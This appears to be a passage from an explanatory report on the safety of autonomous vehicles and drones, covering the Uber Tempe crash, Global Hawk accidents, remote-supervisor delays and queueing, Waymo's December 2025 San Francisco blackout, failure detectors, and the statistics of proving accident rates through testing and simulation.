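The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact.

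The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people watch an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and might not have risked watching a show if the car had often needed her to intervene.

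Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with its braking switched on, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Its managers rarely checked the videos that would have shown an operator using a phone.

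The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. The design deserves more blame than that ranking suggests. Uber's engineers made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Global Hawk without a pilot's judgement

Taking people out of routine control does not necessarily make a machine safe. Global Hawk could taxi, take off, fly and land by following its mission plan. Its early accidents involved this preprogrammed automation, so they are evidence about removing people rather than about learned control.

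On 29 March 1999, staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tested a radio command that ends an aircraft's flight. They did not know that a Global Hawk was flying over China Lake in California, high enough to receive the signal. The drone carried out the command and crashed, at a cost of about $45 million. *Innovative Development* attributes the loss to poor coordination of radio frequencies, but notes that there was no human in the loop who could disregard the command. A pilot would very likely have questioned an order to destroy a healthy aircraft.

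On 6 December 1999, another Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and its crew ordered it to taxi. It accelerated towards 155 knots (178 mph) and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* put the damage at $5.3 million.

Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the speed to the planning software, which inserted 155 knots, a normal speed for a descent, whenever two successive points on the route differed enough in height. Its developers had not expected two points on the ground to differ that much. The crew did not know the speed when they gave the order. Overworked planners also contributed to the accident by not validating the taxi commands for that backup landing.

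Later automation had similar trouble with false information. In June 2017, a Global Hawk's navigation system produced bad data, and the aircraft did not detect the error. According to Air Force Times (2018), it rolled almost upside down, dived and broke up over California, although a crew was on duty on the ground.

Two US Army drones show how automation can replace one kind of accident with another. Pilots standing near the runway landed the Hunter by hand, while the Shadow landed automatically. Williams found human factors in 15 of 32 Hunter accidents, including seven landing errors by those pilots. Human factors were involved in 5 of 24 Shadow accidents, and failures of the automatic landing system were involved in another 6. These counts are not adjusted for flight hours, so they do not establish which drone was safer.

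### When a supervisor helps

Supervision looks most promising when the person and the machine do different parts of the job. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work had better results than those in which both did the same task, although other differences between the experiments may explain this. For a delivery drone, a person might judge whether a garden is suitable while the software holds the aircraft steady in the wind. Having the person check the motor speeds as well would add little benefit and create more chances to interfere with the software.

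The supervisor also needs to see what the machine is about to do. A screen showing "taxi at 155 knots" would probably have saved the second Global Hawk. The supervisor then needs controls that allow a useful response. According to Williams, the pilot of Helios, a high-altitude drone, had only autopilot-style controls in June 2003 and could not stabilise the aircraft in turbulence before it broke apart.

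Supervisors will make mistakes, so a single mistake should not be enough to cause an accident. A console can block a transfer of control when its levers do not match, and a car can stay behind a school bus until the bus's stop arms fold, even if a remote agent says it can go.

Someone also has to check that the supervisor is paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber put two operators back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the cameras only began to address the oversight failures.

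Even an attentive supervisor may miss a fault that appears once in 200 hours, and the operating company would have too few cases to tell how often this happens. The company could insert simulated faults into supervisors' displays, as airports show images of fake weapons on baggage scanners' screens. Supervisors would get practice at noticing faults, and the company could measure what share they catch and how often they intervene in a flight that was going well.

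## Calling the supervisor in time: warning, delay and workload

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents respond to requests from its cars but do not watch the cars. About 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. A car therefore gets help only if its software detects the trouble and an agent is free to respond.

### Five seconds to an obstacle

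Suppose a delivery drone flying at 20 metres per second (45 mph) detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead. It will reach the obstacle in five seconds. Before then, the software has to determine that it needs help and send an alarm to the supervisor over the radio link. The supervisor has to find the right screen, understand the picture and choose a command. The command then has to travel back over the link, and the drone has to carry it out.

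Braking alone uses most of the 100 metres. In simulations reported in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), small four-rotor drones flying at 5 metres per second needed about 4 metres to stop. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 20 metres per second the same drone would need about 64 metres. That leaves about 36 metres, or 1.8 seconds at that speed, for the rest of the handover.

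People need longer than that. In simulators, drivers behind the wheel typically take two to three seconds to take over after an alarm, and some take far longer. The Uber operator in Tempe took about a second just to get from looking up to holding the wheel. A remote supervisor has further disadvantages. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, human factors researcher Alan Hobbs points out that remote pilots cannot feel turbulence or smell smoke, and that a sudden emergency may startle them after a long, uneventful watch.

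The table adds up the delays in a fairly optimistic handover. It allows one second for the alarm, which is about the average delay of a recent failure detector described below.

| Step | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises the alarm | 1 s | 20 m |
| Link carries the alarm | 0.15 s | 3 m |
| Supervisor understands and sends a command | 3 s | 60 m |
| Link carries the command | 0.15 s | 3 m |
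| Drone brakes to a halt | 6.4 s | 64 m |
| Total | 10.7 s | 150 m |

The drone would hit the obstacle before it could stop. The supervisor could take over just in time if the drone flew at 15 metres per second or could detect obstacles 150 metres away, and a company could write either condition into its operating limits. A swerve might need less room than a stop, but the supervisor would have to judge which way was clear.

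The link takes the least time of any step. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American agents and 250 milliseconds to its agents abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects figures from other driverless car companies. May Mobility's delay averages 100 to 140 milliseconds but reaches 500 at worst. Motional's is 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Even in half a second, the drone would travel only 10 metres.

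The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters more when someone is steering by video, because every correction arrives late, than when someone is answering a question. The office also asks whether a slow connection could explain the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. That seems unlikely, since the car had stopped and the agent was in Michigan.

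Losing the link is more serious, and several companies have designed their cars to pull over if they cannot reach an agent in time. But such a fallback may not start if the supervisor's workstation fails while the link still works. The Global Hawk that crashed in North Dakota in 2021 had a programmed return to base for this kind of failure. According to Marchbank, Air Force investigators found that it would have made a normal approach if its pilot had cut the link.

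A supervisor's answer can also arrive too late to be safe. Borghoff and colleagues made each human authorisation expire after 15 seconds, so that it could not launch a mission against a threat that had since changed. They chose this limit for a simulated military task, and a delivery drone would travel 300 metres in 15 seconds. They also cite an experiment in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI output from faulty, so a hurried supervisor may accept whatever the software proposes.

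### How a controller can signal that it is out of its depth

A neural network's output can look normal even in an unfamiliar situation, so engineers need another way to detect trouble. They can train several copies of the controller and compare their proposed actions, which tend to differ where the training data were sparse. They can also measure how much the current camera image differs from the training images, or train a separate failure detector on either labelled successes and failures or successes alone.

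Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared these methods on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot. Their own detector was trained only on successful demonstrations. It scores how poorly the next images match what normally follows, given the recent images and commanded movements. The test covered 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with 20 kinds of failure. For methods that score one camera at a time, the table gives the wrist camera results.

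| Warning signal | Failures missed | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Images do not fit the commanded movement | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar images | 38.1% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement between three copies of the controller | 67.8% | 2.5% |
| Wide spread in one controller's proposed actions | 70.6% | 0% |
| General-purpose vision-language model watching the video | 82.2% | 16.2% |

Disagreement between copies was a poor warning signal, partly because copies trained on the same examples and given the same images can make the same mistake. It caught none of the ten failures in which the camera froze. The unfamiliar-image score caught every run with simulated blood on the lens, but only 4 of 20 runs in which a needle slipped, perhaps because each image looked normal on its own. The vision-language model did little better than random alarms.

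The best result needs some caution, partly because the team that developed the winning detector also adapted its rivals, which may favour the winner. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, the same detector missed more than half of the failures. The researchers caused most of the failures deliberately, and the detector missed 1 percent of these, compared with about 12 percent of those that arose naturally. It raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, but took 3.4 seconds when the robot had started from an unfamiliar arrangement.

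Combining signals can catch more failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two signals crosses its threshold. One signal is based on erratic actions, and the other can warn earlier. When Huang and colleagues combined their detector with the unfamiliar-image score in this way, it missed only 2.8 percent of failures, but false alarms rose to 3.8 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that detection speed can be misleading, because a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run looks fast.

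### Setting the alarm threshold from past runs

A detector produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must go before the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from past runs. The engineers run the machine until they have N successes, note the highest score in each, and sort these N peaks from lowest to highest. If α is the share of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm, then:

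threshold = the k-th lowest peak, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs and an α of 5 percent, which makes k equal to 19, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and setting off a false alarm. This reasoning works for any detector, however its scores are distributed. Limiting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 successful runs to set the threshold.

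The threshold can also vary during a run, as in *FailureSpot* (2026), because scores rise and fall even when a task is going well. In the surgical test, a varying threshold eliminated the two false alarms in 80 successful runs but raised the share of failures it missed from 4.4 to 12.5 percent.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers could meet it while missing nearly every failure. It also holds only on average over many possible calibrations, and one set of 19 runs may happen to contain only low peaks. The chance that all 19 fall in the lowest 90 percent of peaks from successful runs is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent. So about one threshold in seven would give false alarms in more than 10 percent of successful runs.

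Most importantly, future runs must resemble past ones. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *SAFECAST* by calibrating a standard detector on a robot arm's ordinary runs, then changing the objects, clutter and lighting. With one controller, the detector scored 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. That score is high because more than half of the runs failed, but a detector that does worse is still not a useful safeguard.

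The team then also trained and calibrated the detector on deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions. Its score rose to 0.54, still below 0.73. With a second controller, it reached 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. A drone company that set its threshold using summer flights would therefore need to check it again before winter.

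Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the hypothetical delivery fleet had a detector as good as the best surgical one, which caught 95.6 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5 percent of normal flights. In 250,000 flights a year, it would catch about 24 of the 25 failures and raise about 6,250 false alarms. A supervisor with ten drones would get a false alarm about every 48 minutes, which is not much work. But only about one alarm in 260 would be real, and people who keep finding nothing wrong are likely to start dismissing alarms without looking.

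### How many drones can call one supervisor

Besides alarms, drones send routine questions, such as where to lower a parcel. Suppose each of ten drones calls 1.2 times an hour, and the supervisor spends two minutes on each call. Twelve calls an hour take 24 minutes, so the supervisor is busy 40 percent of the time.

That sounds comfortable, but calls do not arrive at even intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, calls arrive at random and vary in length around the average. The chance that a call has to wait equals the share of time the supervisor is busy, here 40 percent. If b is that share:

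average wait = call length × b / (1 − b) = 120 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 80 seconds

This average includes the calls that get an immediate answer. The 40 percent that wait do so for 200 seconds on average.

| Drones per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 40% | 80 seconds |
| 15 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 24 | 96% | 48 minutes |
| 26 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

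With 26 drones, calls create 62 minutes of work for the supervisor every hour, so the queue never clears. Delays become a problem well before that, since going from 10 drones to 20 doubles the work but makes the average wait six times as long.

When two supervisors share one queue of calls from 20 drones, instead of taking ten drones each, the average wait falls from 80 seconds to about 23. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a policy that learns when a call is worthwhile from how well a robot is doing alone and how much past help had accomplished. In simulation and in a study with human operators, it achieved more progress per call than a fixed threshold did and reduced the operators' workload. Those robots were exploring, though, so failing to call delayed them rather than causing a crash.

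All of these waits are too long for a hazard that leaves five seconds to act. A company can rely on calling the supervisor only when the problem leaves minutes to act, as the first collision at Tolleson did, or when the drone can wait somewhere safe and has enough battery to do so.

The model also assumes that drones call independently. If a sudden wind makes all ten call at once, the last will wait about 18 minutes, longer than a 12-minute flight. A lasting surge is worse. If every drone calls five times as often, they could make up to 60 calls an hour, but the supervisor can answer only 30. Because a waiting drone makes no further calls, the queue would level off with about five of the ten drones waiting or getting help at any moment, for about ten minutes each.

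### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to cross, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

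In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars coped with dark signals for about five hours from noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, replies slowed and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The surge came around sunset, but the filing does not give a reason for the timing. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing shows that 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both overstate the number, putting it at more than 1,500. The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of them. Waymo says traffic caused some of these stops but does not separate them from the stops spent waiting for an agent, so the size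 of the backlog is unknown.

The filing also leaves out much of the harm. It mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move, but SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge had overloaded this line too, so people trying to clear the road also had to wait. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

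A shortage of agents may not have caused the whole delay. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that the outage had also affected local connectivity, and more agents would not have helped a car that could not reach them. The filing does not mention a connectivity problem.

Waymo's February figures work out at about 43 cars per agent. If calls took two minutes, as in the drone example, the agents could keep up only if each car called less than about 0.7 times an hour. Real calls may be much shorter. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual workload because all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their cars request help. An earlier letter from his office cites a former Waymo operator who in 2021 reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, but that account is second-hand and out of date.

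Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. His criticism is persuasive for the last hour, when the queue was already growing. It is less clear that Waymo should have stopped at noon, when the cars were operating well. But the company knew that its cars sent requests for help at some dark signals, so it could have foreseen a surge of requests during a widespread outage.

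Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change leaves more decisions to the software, which seems reasonable given how many dark signals the cars crossed that day.

Both changes are specific to power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It is not known whether the agents were overloaded that time. An alert based on queue length would work whatever the cause. A drone company could use the same measure to stop new take-offs once, say, three calls are waiting, while the drones already in the air still have enough battery to get home.

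## Setting a safety target and counting the test hours it needs

Before a company can test whether its drones are safe enough to fly without supervisors, it has to set a target for how rare accidents must be. It also has to decide which accidents count, because testing a limit on all crashes takes far less flying than testing a limit on deaths.

### No worse, better, or below a fixed limit

A common target is that the new system should be no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists versions of this principle in transport safety and in the US regulation of medical products. For the hypothetical delivery fleet, it would mean at most 4 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, its rate with supervisors watching. The company would save the supervisors' wages, but people under the flight paths would be no safer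 than before, even if the supervised drones were dangerous.

The company could instead promise that its drones will be safer by a stated factor. Being four times as safe, for example, would mean 1 accident per 100,000 hours. With this target, the public would share in the benefit, but proving the claim would take longer. If unsupervised drones are in fact safer, the delay would mean more people hurt by supervised ones.

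A regulator could also set an absolute limit per hour, regardless of the supervised rate. This protects the public if the supervised rate is a poor benchmark, but someone has to justify the number.

None of these targets limits the total number of accidents. The supervised fleet has 2 accidents a year. If cheaper flights let it grow tenfold, the same rate would mean 20 a year, and even a fleet four times as safe would have 5. People living near the delivery centre would bear much of that risk, even if they never order anything, because so many flights pass over them. A limit on the yearly risk to any one household would protect them better, since the company would have to make each flight safer as it grew.

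British safety practice adds a duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", even when they are already below the limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that this duty has been met, and that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose that over ten years the supervised fleet would have 15 accidents over roads and fields and 5 in customers' gardens, while the unsupervised fleet would have 3 and 12. The total falls from 20 to 15, so the unsupervised fleet meets the "no worse" target, but accidents in gardens, where children play, more than double. Waymo's reported improvements are also uneven, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers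 would have had, but only 48 percent fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. A separate limit for drone accidents in gardens would expose the increase there, but it would lengthen the test, because halving a limit doubles the accident-free hours needed to prove it.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. Then:

chance of no accident in n hours = e^(−rn)

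When rn equals 3, this chance is about 5 percent. So if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a company would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of flying n hours without an accident. Turned round, the rule gives the length of the test:

accident-free hours needed = 3 / target rate

To show that it matches a rate of 4 accidents per 100,000 hours, the fleet needs to fly 75,000 hours without an accident, which would take 18 months. Showing a rate of 1 per 100,000 would take 300,000 accident-free hours, or six years. Any accident during the test would increase the hours needed.

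| Accidents in the test | Hours to show 4 per 100,000 | Hours to show 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 119,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 157,000 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 194,000 | 775,000 |

The company should choose its row before the test starts. If it plans for no accidents but extends the test to 119,000 hours after an accident, it gets a second chance to pass. A fleet whose accident rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

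If a test has "95 percent confidence", drones that miss the target would pass it at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that drones which pass have a 95 percent chance of meeting the target.

An unsupervised fleet can fail this test even if it is safer than the supervised one. A fleet exactly as safe as the supervised one would fail 19 times out of 20, and a fleet with a quarter of the supervised fleet's accident rate would have only a 47 percent chance of completing 75,000 hours without an accident. A regulator could make the test easier by accepting drones that might be slightly less safe than the supervised fleet, but it would have to specify how much less safe.

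A test would reveal a high accident rate quickly. If the unsupervised rate were 26 per 100,000 hours, as estimated from the replayed interventions, the first accident would come after about four weeks on average. But the test would expose the public to the risk it measures, which is a good reason to start it over empty land.

The benchmark of 4 accidents per 100,000 hours is also uncertain. It comes from two accidents in 50,000 hours, so the true supervised rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 14 per 100,000 hours. A company whose drones have a rate below 4 without supervisors has therefore not quite shown that they are as safe as supervised drones. A longer supervised record would make the comparison more reliable.

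### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do this. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

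Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for harder questions, all at 95 percent confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with none during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent lower than human drivers', with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

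They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on the road. They were right that deployment would have to come first, since Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers. But the mileage has grown much faster than their examples assumed. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. At that rate of about 17 million miles a month, Waymo covers in about six weeks what the imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover in a year. Its total is larger than every injury and crash figure in the table, and at the same pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

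However, the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's summary figures combine deaths with serious injuries, listing three crashes that caused one or the other. If one of the three killed someone, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and if all three did, to about 711 million. The benchmark may also be too easy to beat because it includes many older cars, as Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. The death rate for human driving also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

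At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, the two longest tests for deaths would still take more than 40 years and more than 50 years. Tests that long are for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, or for a regulator who wants a precise rate. A large improvement is much easier to detect. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80 percent, a test of 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have about an 87 percent chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers.

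### Accidents too rare to test for

Some targets are too strict for any fleet to verify by testing. Aircraft regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this under the zero-failure rule would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. The 100 delivery drones would need about 3,400 years of flying day and night to log them.

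The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument long before driverless cars, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that statistical methods would need impossible amounts of testing for life-critical software. They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, but they showed that this still requires excessive testing. The other is to run separately written programs side by side and multiply their failure rates together. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then fail together once in 10 billion hours, but only if their failures are unrelated, and programmers may well make the same mistake in the same difficult case.

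Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion about what they called ultra-high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

The delivery fleet's target of 4 accidents per 100,000 hours is modest enough to test, but a target for deaths might not be. If one accident in 100 killed someone, showing that the drones match the supervised death rate would take 7.5 million hours without a death, which the fleet would need 150 years to fly. The company can therefore use test flights to measure how often the drones crash, but it needs other evidence about how often a crash kills someone.

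### When hours do not add up

The zero-failure rule assumes that every test hour uses the same drone in the same conditions and is independent of every other hour, but none of these assumptions holds for real fleets.

Software updates change the drone. If the company updates its controller every three months, each version flies only 12,500 hours. Even with no accidents, those hours show only that the version's rate is below 24 accidents per 100,000 hours, barely better than the 26 estimated for drones without supervisors. Combining the hours from all versions gives a much lower limit, but it is valid only if no update made the drone less safe. The Amazon update did make its drones less safe, leading two of them to cut their motors in mid-air.

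An overall test result may not hold in a new place or season, where conditions differ. Suppose 2 percent of the 75,000 test hours were in snow. Those 1,500 hours would show only that the accident rate in snow is below 200 per 100,000 hours, so the company could not use the overall result to justify opening a service in a snowy city. Waymo's record in Atlanta is also too short. Its cars drove 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, which Waymo lists as a 100 percent reduction. Under the zero-failure rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of the same clean record. In Austin, where Waymo had driven 21 million miles without such a crash, the upper limit is 0.14 and the human benchmark is 0.17, which is just enough to show a lower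 rate than that of human drivers.

Shared faults are the most dangerous exception for a fleet. The 75,000 hours take 18 months, so a rare event that affects the whole city, such as a violent gust or a fault in satellite positioning, has only 18 months to occur. By the same rule, 18 months without such an event is compatible with up to two a year. If two such events a year each brought down ten drones, the fleet would have 20 accidents a year from this cause alone, or 40 per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target the company thought it had met. For shared faults, the company should count months of operation rather than drone hours, so adding drones will not shorten the test.

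### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a test that counts them needs fewer hours. Suppose the company knew that one near miss in ten becomes an accident. A target of 4 accidents per 100,000 hours would then correspond to 40 near misses in the same number of hours, and 7,500 hours without a near miss would be enough, which the fleet flies in eight weeks.

The weakness of predicting serious crashes from less serious ones is that the ratio between them can vary. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had about 1,023 injury crashes and 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Waymo had about 182 and 3, or about 61 to 1. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious crashes, an overestimate. The same method would underestimate serious crashes for a drone that rarely brushes a branch but occasionally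 falls from 200 feet. The ratio may also change without a supervisor, because some near misses would have been crashes if a supervisor hadn't stepped in.

Poor records make this worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows or overrides a car's next move. It can fail by overriding a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one. If both appear in the log only as "failure", an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. A drone company should therefore record needless stops and missed hazards separately.

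A falling number of interventions is weak evidence too. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that extrapolating the trend can help a company plan but cannot support a safety claim. Supervisors may also intervene less because they have stopped paying attention.

### What prior evidence is worth

The zero-failure rule ignores what engineers learned before the test by inspecting the drone's design, testing its parts and flying it in simulation. Bayesian methods start from a belief based on such evidence, called a prior, and update it with the test results. Ordinary versions require a probability for every possible accident rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the drone meets its design goal, and then assumes the worst prior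 that fits it.

Suppose the design goal is 100 times safer than the target of 4 accidents per 100,000 hours. For an accident-free test, the worst case is that the drone either only just meets the goal or only just misses the target. The 90 percent belief that it meets the goal gives odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence needs 19 to 1, so the test has to slightly more than double the odds. A test of 19,000 hours is long enough, because a drone that only just meets the goal would almost certainly complete it without an accident, while one that only just misses the target would do so 47 percent of the time.

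| Confidence in the design goal before the test | Accident-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 130,000 |
| 50% | 74,000 |
| 90% | 19,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the danger of relying on prior confidence. Someone who starts out 95 percent confident needs no test flights, so the safety claim rests entirely on the prior. For cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 90 percent prior confidence in meeting a similar goal cuts the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10 percent raises it to 476 million. They suggest basing this confidence partly on how often similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their engineers believed. That is reasonable for a simple emergency-stop system with a long history, but a new learned controller has few predecessors, so 90 percent would be hard to defend.

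One accident can also undo the advantage. A drone that met the goal would almost never crash, so a crash suggests that the prior was wrong. If the assessor accepts that the true rate could be as low as one accident per 100 million hours, a single accident raises the required test time from 19,000 hours to about 226,000, nearly twice what the ordinary rule requires after one accident.

The same method can apply evidence from one setting to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. Their assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer.

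The number of test hours a software update needs depends on how confident the company is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has flown its 19,000 accident-free hours. If we apply the formula of Zhao and colleagues to the drones, a company that is certain needs no more flying. At 99 percent confidence, the new version needs about 5,000 accident-free hours, which the fleet flies in just over five weeks. At 80 percent, it needs about 48,000 hours, which takes nearly a year, so a company that updates its software every three months would never finish testing one version before releasing the next. Waymo's engineers presumably did not expect their August 2025 release to make cars drive past stopped school buses, so 99 percent is a high level of confidence to claim for any update that changes how a machine predicts or decides.

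## Searching for failures in simulation and by mathematical proof

The hypothetical delivery fleet cannot fly 75,000 accident-free hours for every software update. A simulator can run many copies of a drone at once, and nobody gets hurt when one crashes. But if a fault occurs once in 10,000 ordinary deliveries, finding it would take about 10,000 simulated deliveries on average, so testers simulate conditions that are more likely to cause failures. For some neural networks, they can also prove mathematically that no input in a stated range produces a dangerous output.

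### Making rare failures common

The simplest approach is a scenario library, a set of situations that every new software version must handle. The fleet's library might include a crane on the route, a cable above a garden and a lidar that reports a landing while the drone is still at 200 feet. Zheng and colleagues describe two programs that use large AI models to write such scenarios for cars. TARGET works from traffic rules, and SAFE from crash reports and road sketches. A library stops old faults from returning unnoticed, but it contains only situations somebody has seen or imagined.

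Fuzzing automatically generates thousands of unusual combinations of events. It needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the drone behaved correctly. For example, the oracle should count a completed delivery as a failure if the pilot ordered the drone to stop on the way.

In adaptive stress testing, a second program controls the gusts and sensor errors and searches for a likely way to crash the drone. It often learns by reinforcement learning, with a score such as:

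score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − penalty for missing a crash

When the drone avoids a crash, the penalty grows with the distance by which it missed. Suppose the drone hits a wall after either three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 20, or one violent gust with a probability of 1 in a million. If the moderate gusts are independent, their combined probability is 1 in 8,000, so they score higher. The search therefore favors likelier failures over ones that require extreme weather. It finds a plausible path to a crash but doesn't estimate the crash rate, because there may be thousands of other paths.

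Importance sampling does estimate the rate. Suppose a strong gust hits one real flight in 1,000 and knocks the drone into a wall one time in ten, which makes one crash in 10,000 flights. Testers simulate 10,000 flights but put a strong gust in half of them, so they get about 500 crashes instead of one. They then correct for having made gusts 500 times too common:

weight of each crash = real chance of a gust / simulated chance = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

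estimated crash rate = 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 10,000

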